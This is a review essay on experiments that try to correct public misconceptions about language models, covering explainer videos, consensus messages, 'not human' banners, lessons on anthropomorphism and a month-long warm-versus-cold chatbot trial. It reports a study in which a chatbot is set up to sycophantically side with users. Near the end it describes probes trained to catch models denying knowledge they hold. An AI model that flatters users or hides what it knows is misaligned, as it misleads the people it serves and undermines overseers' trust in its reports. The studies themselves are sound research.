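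The famous fall in intention to get vaccinated occurred in the most worried group, which had only about 240 members, or roughly 80 in each condition, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about 4 to 34 points. A second round of questions couldn't show whether the fall lasted, because too many of the worried participants had dropped out. *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated the experiment and did not find the effect.

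Another alarming result about vaccines has failed to replicate. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, found that presenting myths beside the corresponding facts increased belief in the myths. Ecker and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, tried to reproduce this increase but found none, either immediately or after seven days. Their corrections reduced misconceptions.

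In the flu study, a correction made belief in the myth considerably less common but did not measurably increase intentions to get vaccinated. This may be because few people were undecided, as 37% of the sample said they were very likely to get vaccinated and 34% said they were very unlikely to. Belief in the myth may also have reflected a general distrust of vaccines, in which case, as Nyhan and Reifler point out, correcting one myth at a time is unlikely to help.

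### Five weeks of lessons on GM food

The best evidence for the deficit model comes from a longer course of teaching. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) taught American undergraduates the science behind GM food. According to the University of Rochester, where McPhetres worked, 231 students took part over five weeks, and a biologist vetted the materials. The lessons used freely available videos and infographics to explain how genetic modification works, without claiming that GM food was safe or good, and students were encouraged to make up their own minds.

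*Modifying attitudes on genetic modification*, from the Canadian trade association Ag-West Bio, reports that 68% of the students who had learned about GM food were willing to eat it at the end, compared with 46% of a control group. That is a big difference for a few hours of videos. If the groups were about the same size, the true gap was probably between 10 and 35 points. The taught students also had more positive attitudes and saw less risk. The university says 22% of them saw no risk at all, while Ag-West Bio says 27%, compared with 16% of the control group.

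The study's participants were students, at an age when opinions about food may not be very firm, and they received extra course credit. After five weeks of videos on genetic modification, they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Students who say on a questionnaire that they would eat GM food also may not buy it. The effect would probably be smaller among middle-aged shoppers who have avoided GM food for years, but the experiment has not been repeated often enough, or with varied enough groups, to estimate how much smaller.

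Still, the result fits the survey finding by Allum and colleagues that knowledge of genetics predicted attitudes to GM food when general science knowledge barely did, since genetics is what these students learned. The lessons also avoided some of the obstacles described above. They didn't tell students that they were wrong about safety, so there was less to argue with, and the course credit kept students attending who might not have chosen to learn about the subject. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching skeptical consumers the science of biotech crops may calm their fear* (2019) quotes a suggestion by McPhetres and colleagues to spend less on telling the public that products are safe and more on basic teaching of this kind.

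### Telling people what scientists agree on

Few people have five weeks to study genetics, but telling them that nearly all the experts agree takes much less time. In a 2015 Pew report that Scott and colleagues cite, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Someone who doesn't know that the experts agree might change their mind on hearing it, just as most people accept a diagnosis without studying medicine.

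Telling people that scientists agree on something slightly increases their belief in it. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found that such messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, but raised belief in the facts themselves by only 0.12 standard deviations. A 2024 experiment on climate change with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries had a similar result. The message clearly corrected people's ideas about what scientists think, but changed their own beliefs about the climate by around a tenth of a standard deviation at most.

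The gap between those two effects makes sense. The message states that scientists agree, so a reader who takes it in will get that question right. To change their own opinion, they also have to trust the scientists and have no prior reason to discount them. An effect of 0.12 would be disappointing from a course of lessons, but a consensus message is a single sentence that a health agency can show to millions of people.

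### Which explanations apply to language models

All of these studies had a correct answer to teach, and it stayed the same for years. The genetics that McPhetres's students learned is still true. Much of what people believe about language models concerns what they can do, and a lesson on that can go out of date within a term. Overconfidence therefore means something different for language models. A person who is certain that chatbots can't solve new puzzles may have checked carefully a year ago, whereas the opponents of genetically modified food in Fernbach's study were mostly wrong about things that had been in textbooks for decades. Facts about how the models work last longer, so the comparison with these studies is closer there. Respondents told the Searchlight Institute that ChatGPT looks up answers in a database, for example. The institute didn't ask how sure they were, but that would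 be easy to do.

People can also learn something by trying a chatbot themselves, but they can't judge the general safety of vaccines or modified tomatoes by trying one. Someone who thinks a language model only retrieves stored answers can make up a puzzle and watch the model solve it. This gives teachers an advantage over vaccine educators in correcting beliefs about ability. It doesn't help with beliefs about mechanism, since regular users were as likely as anyone else to believe that the model looks up answers in a database. It may also make beliefs about consciousness harder to correct, because a layperson who doubts experts' assurances about GM food has only other people's word to go on, while one who thinks a chatbot has feelings may be relying on months of conversation with it.

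Consensus messages are the clearest example of a method that doesn't carry over to questions about AI consciousness, because the researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed did not agree. The typical researcher thought it very unlikely that AI already had subjective experience, but a sizeable minority gave much higher estimates. An honest message would have to include this disagreement, and people might reasonably take it as permission to believe what they liked. Consensus messages could work against the claim that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, which no expert on language models would defend. But experiments on climate change and GM food suggest that the messages would change people's beliefs about expert opinion more than their own opinions.

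Cultural cognition probably applies to some beliefs about AI and not to others. It should matter most for beliefs about whether AI is dangerous, because the answer affects how far government should restrain business. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that values can divide people on a question like this before the parties have taken sides, and party lines on AI are less settled than on climate change. Individualists and egalitarians have less obvious reason to disagree about how a program picks its next word. That could change if debates about AI become more partisan, because people may start to treat statements about the technology as signs of which side the speaker is on.

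Some people are probably absolutely opposed to some uses of AI too, and would object to a machine writing novels or comforting the bereaved however well it did so. The surveys of AI attitudes described earlier don't show how common this is, because they didn't include a question like the one Scott and colleagues asked about GM food. Such opponents may have no false beliefs about language models to correct. Gray and Schein's criticism would apply here as well, so a researcher should find out what harm opponents think AI does before deciding that evidence can't change their minds.

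The flu study found that people can change a belief without changing their intentions, and this seems the safest of its findings to apply to language models. There is much less reason to worry that correcting a myth about chatbots will make nervous people more hostile to them, because the equivalent result for vaccines has held up poorly.

The deficit model is hard to apply to language models. Experts mostly approved of GM food and the public mostly didn't, so the model clearly predicted that learning the science would make people more accepting. But many AI experts are afraid of what they are building. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious may also be one of its keenest users, and a successful correction could make that person like it less. A course like McPhetres's could probably teach people how language models work, but there is no good reason to expect all of them to view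 the technology more favourably afterwards.

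## Experiments that describe language models to people in different ways

A few researchers have tested explanations of language models directly, by giving different groups of people different accounts of the same technology.

In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had no motives. Everyone then talked to it. The descriptions influenced how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found the chatbot. But the chatbot was new to them, and people who already use ChatGPT might be harder to sway.

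### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on beliefs about language models in general. The team, led from Princeton University, recruited 470 US adults in November 2024, all of whom said they knew little about AI and had no background in computing. About a quarter watched no video. The rest watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and a similar account of how models learn from huge amounts of text.

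In the machine video, the narrator explained next-word prediction. Viewers saw how a model might continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the" with likely words such as "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covered what people use language models for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model to talking with a close friend "who truly cares about you", and ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings".

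Everyone then rated language models from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable) on 40 capacities, such as doing computations, having intentions and feeling happy. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three categories by how people's answers clustered.

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
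| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded ratings of five capacities that the narrator had mentioned, so viewers weren't only repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference to the ratings, so people who had just learned how a model picks its words attributed about as much mind to it as people who had watched nothing.

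The details of the experiment make it hard to argue that hype changes people's minds and explanation doesn't.

### Whether the explanation failed

Outside the companion group, ratings of emotional capacities averaged 1.62 on a scale that started at 1, so a correction could have lowered the average by at most 0.62 points. With about 117 people per group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.2 points. The experiment might therefore have been too imprecise to detect the effect of a video that reduced the emotion people attributed to language models by a third.

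Low ratings like these are typical. According to earlier research summarised in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people attribute less capacity for experience than for agency to AI, and their ratings of experience vary less from one AI to another. Colombatto's surveys of ChatGPT users also found that people rated its intelligence above its capacity to feel.

The average can be low even when a few people believe firmly. If nine people in ten answered 1 and the tenth answered 7, the average would be 1.6. A group of 116 would then include only about a dozen firm believers, and group averages can't show whether the machine video changed those people's minds.

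The lack of room for ratings to fall doesn't fully explain why they didn't. In a follow-up in August 2025, Chen and colleagues used ten of the 40 capacities, including having free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. Ratings of those five averaged 2.14 in 2024 and 2.19 in 2025, so they could have fallen by more than a point, but the researchers again reported no fall after the machine video. It's debatable, though, whether attributing beliefs or intentions to a language model is a mistake. Some philosophers would say that a system has a belief if it stores information and acts on it.

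Many of the cognitive ratings were accurate. Language models literally do computations, and a chatbot can recall what a user told it ten minutes ago. Someone who gave "remembering things" a 5 before the machine video had no reason to lower that rating afterwards. If the video had lowered these ratings, it would arguably have made people less accurate.

The narrator of the machine video also left minds out of the explanation, and never said that language models have no feelings or that any common belief about them is false. Viewers had to draw those conclusions themselves, and they don't clearly follow from word prediction. In Chen and colleagues' companion video, by contrast, the narrator said outright that models show empathy and understanding.

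Even the explanation used some mental language. The narrator introduced "attention", the technical name for how a model weighs the words in its input, as helping the model "pay attention" to clues, and "paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities.

The instructions may also have widened the gap. They asked viewers to base their ratings on prior experience and on what they had just learned from the video. A viewer of the companion video who followed them could raise a rating just to cooperate, and Peters warns against treating that kind of answer as a belief.

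The most obvious misconception for the machine video to correct was that a model looks up its answers. Chen and colleagues asked people who had seen the video how language models generate text, and the wrong options included copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. But they asked only those viewers, so there was no comparison group. The experiment gives good evidence that a short lesson on word prediction doesn't noticeably lower mind attribution, but it leaves open whether the lesson corrects the beliefs it addressed about how models work.

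### What changed besides beliefs about minds

The machine video did make people feel more positive about language models. Its viewers rated them 4.98 on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), compared with 4.48 among people who watched nothing. Viewers of the machine and tool videos were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

Fact-checks of politicians tend to change beliefs but not attitudes, the opposite of what the machine video did. The video's effect on attitudes was more like that of the five-week course on GM food. This comparison is tentative because the improvement in attitudes could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85 points, and Chen and colleagues measured it minutes after the video.

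Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their own ratings. Average confidence rose from 4.47 to 4.95 on a seven-point scale, even though two of the three videos didn't change the ratings. A short video may make people feel they understand language models without changing what they think about them. This is a little worrying, since overconfidence may also keep opponents of GM food from learning more.

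Describing a model in human terms didn't make people trust it more. People who saw models described as companions rated their trust in a model's results at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who saw them described as tools. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that people relied less on an AI for writing when it was presented as having values. People may expect a friend, or anything with values of its own, to be less neutral than a tool.

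In the August follow-up, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, and the companion video again raised mind attribution. This time, they also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Half of its answers also contained a contradiction, such as a statement that divers can visit a sunken city followed by one that diving there is banned.

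Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this share hardly varied with the video they had seen. The one difference was that agreement dropped more for contradictory answers among participants who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its contradictory ones, a drop of 30 points. Among all participants, the drop was 23 points, from 85% to 62%.

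So the machine video seems to have made people more wary of contradictory answers without making them distrust the model in general. This was sensible, but it wouldn't necessarily have helped them get more questions right, because Theta's contradictory answers were correct as often as its consistent ones. It also suggests that the video taught viewers something useful that the mind ratings didn't show.

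### Taking the human words out

Critics of AI journalism often object to saying that a model "thinks" or "decides" because they think these words mislead readers. If they are right, editors could prevent some misconceptions just by choosing different words.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026. They took published articles about language models, or about the systems that recommend films and products, and wrote two versions of each. Depending on the version, participants read that nobody fully understands either "how they think and make the decisions they do" or "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions before and after about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will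 replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The two versions had nearly the same effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the articles on both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Participants also described a screenshot of a chatbot conversation in their own words. Among those who had read about language models, the data on their use of human terms were about 18 times as likely if the articles' wording had no effect as if it had one. An earlier experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues also found that human-sounding descriptions did not affect trust in an AI system overall.

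Hou and colleagues didn't ask participants whether AI has thoughts or feelings, so they could have missed an effect on the beliefs that such words are most likely to influence. They also point out that people encounter this language for years, and that a small effect could matter across a whole population.

The study included a good check on whether reading could change anything in a single session. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but that result is weaker because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed.

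An article's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it uses verbs that usually describe people. This fits the result of the companion video, which made new claims about what language models can do and feel. Removing the word "thinks" from an article that makes no such claims probably won't do much to correct misconceptions.

### Notices that a chatbot is not a person

Policies in places such as New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026). Lawmakers hope the reminders will make users less attached to the chatbots.

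In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to describe a real conflict with someone in their life to a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted the chatbot, how understood and cared for they felt, or how sure they were that they had been in the right.

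This is weak evidence that people resist correction, because few people believe that a human writes a chatbot's answers, as the Searchlight poll showed. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings can still agree that it isn't human, just as they can with a dog.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo make a similar point in the opinion paper that the university's article describes. People in relationships with chatbots know they aren't talking to a person, and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminding isolated users that the one thing that makes them feel less alone is not a person could hurt them. The fear is reasonable, but they did not test it, and they call for research on when reminders help.

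Other participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues saw a banner with a more specific warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some also read that this can harm people's relationships and well-being. Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Participants felt just as understood as before, and they remained about as convinced that they had been in the right and about as willing to apologise.

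Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence. Their results support a more cautious conclusion, that the warnings had little effect on either. The longest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two estimates are almost the same size, and the true effect on people's belief that they were in the right could have been as large as 0.20.

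A chatbot can also remind people in its replies that it is an AI. In the American sample described in *CompanionSim* (2026), replies in which a chatbot disclaimed human traits or referred to being an AI made people like it less and feel less confident in its competence. The paper does not list such replies among those that made a chatbot seem less humanlike. As with the machine video, attitudes changed more readily than beliefs about what the system is.

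### Lessons about treating technology as human

A lesson, unlike a banner, has room to explain why a machine seems human. In *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025) built two online lessons about voice assistants such as Alexa, each about 25 minutes long. These assistants are simpler than today's chatbots but can also seem human.

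One lesson opened with a famous 1944 film of moving triangles and a circle, which viewers can hardly help seeing as characters with motives. It then explained that people respond socially to computers without noticing. The other lesson covered the design features that make assistants seem human, who is most susceptible to them, and how to resist them. Thirty-six students took one lesson and 34 took the other, and all filled in the same questionnaire before and after.

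The students learned the material. On a five-point scale, their understanding of how humanlike features influence users rose from 3.53 to 4.13 after the lesson with the film and from 3.43 to 4.22 after the lesson on design features. Their own tendency to see assistants as human changed much less. Markus and colleagues measured it on four scales after each lesson. Of the eight comparisons, one showed a statistically significant fall, two showed falls that could easily be chance, and five showed no effect. Ratings of how alive and humanlike the assistants seemed started at about 2 out of 5, so again there wasn't much to correct.

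Trust fell more, from 2.29 to 1.96 and from 2.35 to 1.92. The study had no control group. The small change in anthropomorphism is more striking because the students could see what the lessons were for, and any wish to please the researchers would probably have made the change larger.

Taking a course that involves using a language model may increase anthropomorphism. Han surveyed 23 people before and after a course that used ChatGPT to teach beginners programming and text mining. Afterward, they attributed more human psychology to ChatGPT, trusted it more, and worried more about privacy. The study is weak evidence because it was small and had no control group. But "AI literacy" courses often combine an explanation of the technology with plenty of practice, and the practice may counteract any reduction in anthropomorphism from the explanation.

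Other lessons are meant to change how people use a model's answers, with mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not stop people relying on wrong answers from ChatGPT. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson did help students manage their use of a language model in a science task. Someone can learn to check a chatbot's answers without changing their mind about what it is, so the success of such a lesson isn't evidence about whether it corrected misconceptions.

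### Showing sceptics what a model can do

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether watching a model solve a new problem changes the minds of people who believe models only retrieve stored answers. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of AI and on other beliefs.

Experiments from 2015, cited in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), give some reason for caution. People became especially averse to forecasting algorithms after watching them perform, even if they had seen the algorithm beat a human forecaster. An algorithm that outperforms a person still makes errors, and people seem to judge a machine's errors harshly. However, those algorithms made statistical forecasts of uncertain outcomes, which are bound to be off by some amount, whereas a model can solve a logic puzzle without error.

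In the August follow-up, some participants rated language models before using Theta and others rated them afterwards. Among companion viewers, ratings of cognitive capacities were 5.83 from those who hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 from those who had. Among tool viewers, they were 5.33 and 4.79. There was no reliable difference across all the groups together, so these results need repeating. If they hold up, a few contradictory answers from one model, such as Theta, can lower people's opinion of language models in general.

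Telling people how good an AI is has produced only modest changes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received AI recommendations of "over 21" or "under 21", and some also received information about the AI's accuracy. Those who received this information had better-informed beliefs about the "over 21" recommendations. But their estimates of the AI's overall accuracy averaged 68.2%, compared with 67.0% among those without the information, and both groups used its advice in much the same way.

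*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) describes an experiment with 270 Reddit users about an AI assistant built into a social media platform. Displaying more of the assistant's functions led people to believe it had more functions, but did not reliably change their other beliefs about it. Adding a short rationale did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent.

In all these experiments, people seem to have drawn narrow conclusions from what they saw or heard. For example, a sceptic who watches a chatbot solve one logic puzzle may well accept that it can solve logic puzzles but still think it looks up the answers to everything else.

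### Whether correcting one error feeds the other

Telling people that a chatbot is "just" a word predictor may lower their estimates of its abilities, and demonstrating its abilities may encourage them to believe it has a mind. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility directly by trying to correct one error and measuring the other against a model's actual performance.

The machine video comes closest to testing the message about prediction. Reassuringly, ratings of capacities such as reasoning, knowing things and having intelligence did not reliably fall, and viewers became more confident about using a model. But a rating of 5 for "reasoning about things" doesn't show how often a viewer expects a model to solve a given problem. The narrator also presented word prediction as an impressive technology that is transforming society, and presenting it dismissively might well lower expectations.

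The lesson that opened with moving triangles significantly lowered anthropomorphism on only one scale, "agency", where the score fell from 3.64 to 3.47. That scale combines "intentional" and "self-reliant" with "rational" and "intelligent". The lesson was meant to discourage students from seeing machines as human, but it may also have led them to rate the assistants as less intelligent. The combined score can't separate that effect from a change in how intentional the assistants seemed.

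There is somewhat more evidence that seeing a language model as capable encourages people to believe it has a mind. The preprint *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023) reports the result stated in its title, and Han's students also came to see ChatGPT as more human after working with it. In the companion video, the narrator praised the models' knowledge and empathy, and ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities each rose by 0.53 points.

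People's beliefs about what a model can do and whether it feels anything don't always change together, though. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a chatbot with a more human design seemed more humanlike to people, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. A contradictory Theta lowered some people's ratings of cognitive capacities but did not change their ratings of emotional ones. So it should be possible to raise someone's estimate of what a model can do without persuading them that it feels anything.

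Researchers could directly test, at little expense, whether beliefs about a model's abilities and beliefs about its having experiences change together. They could show some people an explanation of word prediction, others a model solving a problem written that morning, others both, and the rest neither. They would then ask everyone how often the model would succeed at specific tasks and how likely it is to have experiences. If the explanation lowered both estimates, or the demonstration raised both, teachers would know that they had to address the two beliefs together.

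*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks and possible remedies, suggests that such a lesson could focus on teaching that fluent and socially appropriate replies don't demonstrate feelings, understanding, expertise or even factual reliability. Learners would then base both their enthusiasm and their worries on evidence of what a system can reliably do. They would stop judging a model by how it talks, a habit that plausibly causes both too much enthusiasm and too much worry.

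## Observations of how use, product design and public voices shape belief

Someone who watches a five-minute video on word prediction may go back to a chatbot that afternoon, and again most days for years. After that single correction, every conversation brings more fluent replies from something that calls itself "I" and seems interested in the user. Engineers and company heads also make conflicting claims about whether AI could be conscious. Researchers who measure beliefs minutes after a lesson can't tell how well its effect lasts through this later exposure. Studies that follow users for weeks can capture more of it, though many can show only correlation, not causation.

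### When people see minds in things

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people are more likely to treat a thing as human when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply to it, when they want to understand and predict it, and when they lack company.

People know more about themselves and each other than about anything else, so they use that knowledge when something unfamiliar resembles a person. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports that children do this with animals, and do it less as they learn about animals from experience or from their culture. A chatbot uses language like a person. Until recently, almost anything that could answer an unexpected question in full sentences was a person, so most adults have no other knowledge to apply.

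Wanting to predict a thing can also lead people to see it as more human. Waytz and colleagues found this in five studies, in which they made a thing seem less predictable or rewarded people for predicting it accurately. In a sixth, treating something as human made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. These were experiments, so the effects are causal, but none involved a language model.

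If the same applies to chatbots, it may explain why the video on word prediction did not lower mind attribution. A user who thinks of a chatbot as an assistant eager to please can guess fairly well how it will respond to criticism. Knowing that it picks each token from a list of probabilities doesn't help the user make that guess. The user can accept the explanation and still find it more useful to think of the chatbot as a person.

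Waytz and colleagues cite research showing that lonely people saw more humanity in their pets and gadgets, and that making people feel lonely led them to describe their pets as more human. The evidence on chatbots is mixed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), participants either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants rated Replika on 22 items, including whether it "has consciousness of itself".

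Among the 78 people who completed the study with Replika, loneliness at the start had almost no relationship with how human they later found it (a correlation of 0.03). Wanting conversation, support or company did predict it (0.40), though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The study was a randomised trial, but people can't be randomly assigned to want company, so this result is only a correlation. It suggests that the theory needs a small amendment, because a lonely person who has given up on company may have little motive to see a friend in a chatbot.

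The theory covers everything from a passing metaphor to a firm belief, and Waytz and colleagues expect the wish to predict things to affect both in the same way. The theory therefore helps explain why people talk about chatbots as if they had minds, but it can't show how many of those people believe that chatbots have them.

### What makes a reply seem conscious

A language model seems more conscious in some replies than in others. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Kang, Yun and colleagues rated 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus for eight features, such as fluency, logical reasoning and empathy. They then asked 123 South Korean adults how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, and calculated which features were associated with each person's ratings.

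Thirty-nine participants tended to rate the AI as more conscious when it reflected on itself, and 35 did when it expressed emotions of its own. Displays of knowledge went with lower ratings for 39 participants. Fluency made the AI seem more conscious to some participants and less conscious to others, and for about a third of all participants, the eight features together didn't reliably predict the ratings.

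The result on knowledge suggests that showing people what a model can do will not convince them that it feels something. But Kang and colleagues did not vary the features directly. A passage full of facts probably answered a factual question, while a passage of self-reflection probably answered a question about the model's nature, so the topic may explain some of the difference. To find out, researchers would have to test versions of the same reply with and without each feature.

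People who used chatbots more often also thought Claude was more likely to be conscious, as Colombatto and Fleming found with ChatGPT. So did people who scored higher on a measure of knowledge about language models. Both correlations were about 0.3, and neither shows causation. Still, the correlation with knowledge fits poorly with the assumption that belief in conscious chatbots comes from ignorance.

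Developers decide how much emotion and self-reflection users see. *Watching AI Think* (2026), for example, reports an experiment in which a chatbot displayed emotionally supportive "thoughts", "thoughts" that stressed expertise, or none before replying to people's personal problems. The display changed how empathetic, understanding and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. A chatbot can seem empathetic without seeming conscious, but developers could change both impressions without altering what the model can do.

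### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

The best causal evidence on how use affects belief comes from a British trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the census. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% of them finished.

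The researchers made five versions of the model by finding a direction in its internal calculations that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, then strengthening or weakening it by a set amount. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version.

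| What participants rated, in points out of 100 | Average difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How far the AI was a friend and not a tool | 14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | 11.0 |
| How far they felt understood by and connected to the AI | 10.3 |
| Whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, and feels pleasure and pain | 4.9 |

The warm versions made AI seem more conscious and also changed people's beliefs about AI in general, but by less than half as much. Most participants still believed that AI is not really conscious, so many people evidently notice that a chatbot seems conscious without concluding that it is.

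In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The difference in what they believed about AI was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that beliefs about AI in general change only after repeated conversations. This is plausible but less certain than the main result, because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

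The researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, and everyone in the trial talked to some version of the model, so the 4.9-point gap may have opened because the warm versions raised belief, the cold ones lowered it, or both. If the cold versions lowered belief, a plain, businesslike chatbot could itself work as a slow correction.

Ordinary products probably have a smaller effect than the gap between warm and cold suggests. If the two warm and two cold versions were evenly spaced, they were on average 1.5 units apart on the researchers' scale of warmth, and a typical model released in 2025 was 0.28 units warmer than the unaltered Llama. Belief rose roughly in a straight line with warmth, so the expected difference between those two models after a month is

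4.9 ÷ 1.5 × 0.28 ≈ 0.9 points out of 100

A change that small would be very hard to see in a national poll, so the trial is consistent with the Sentience Institute's surveys, where results stayed flat even though models became markedly warmer between 2023 and 2025. Longer use might have a larger effect, but the trial lasted only a month. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before, but only 4% did so daily.

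*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another large trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The trial studied loneliness and dependence rather than belief in consciousness, so it bears on the question only indirectly. Some participants typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some to a more expressive one. Those who typed had more emotional conversations and revealed more about themselves than those who talked, so a product can apparently sound more human without getting people more emotionally involved. Participants who felt that ChatGPT shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it at the end, but this is a correlation, and the dependence may have come first.

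People also seem to carry their view of one chatbot over to the next. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk to a plain, unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. The study had no comparison group of people without companions, so it can't show that the companion caused the change. If it did, making one product less humanlike would do little to change the views of people who had already formed them using another.

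### When experience lowers attribution

Experience with chatbots should sometimes make them seem less human. If people draw on what they know about humans because they know little about chatbots, they should do so less as they learn more, just as children rely less on their knowledge of humans as they learn about animals.

The British trial provides some support. Participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, or about five points between the first week and the last. This decline had no comparison group, so people may have grown tired of the questionnaire. But the fall was steeper with the warmer versions, and because the trial assigned versions at random, tiredness alone can't explain the difference. Some of the warmer versions' appeal seems to have worn off.

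The warm versions still affected belief even though participants felt less understood, since the 4.9-point gap was there at the end of the month. Participants also reported more sadness at the end of conversations as the weeks went by, and 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI when the study finished. Most participants doubted that AI is conscious, so many of those who said goodbye must have done so without thinking the AI would mind if they didn't, which makes goodbyes a poor measure of belief.

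Using a chatbot can teach people that its sympathy is repetitive or shallow, but it can also make the idea of a conscious machine more familiar. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the product.

### When the chatbot itself says no

Many users can get a correction by asking the chatbot itself whether it is conscious. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) put 51 general questions about consciousness and experience to Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, three families of models that anyone can download and run. A mid-sized Qwen model gave "yes" an average probability of 97% when the questions were about humans and 12% when they were about itself, or 5% if it reasoned first. The larger Llama and GPT-OSS models also usually answered no about themselves.

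A sceptical user might suspect that a model has learned to answer no even when its internal activity indicates yes. To look for signs of this, Kaiser and Enderby used questions with known answers to train simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the true answer was yes or no. Some training examples came from models instructed to answer yes or no regardless of the truth, so that the classifiers would learn to separate a model's stated answer from what its internal activity indicated was true.

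The most reliable classifier could detect when models denied knowledge they almost certainly had, for example about computer hacking. On sentience, its results generally matched the models' denials. Two other classifiers sometimes gave different results, but they also did worse in the researchers' tests. This is fairly good evidence that these models weren't lying, but not that they were right, because, as Kaiser and Enderby point out, a system can be truthful and still not know whether it is sentient.

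A chatbot's denial that it is conscious may not settle the matter for a user, for several reasons. The simplest is that the user has to ask. A chatbot may say "I" in every reply, but under OpenAI's published rules, which Kaiser and Enderby quote, its models should not bring up their own consciousness unprompted.

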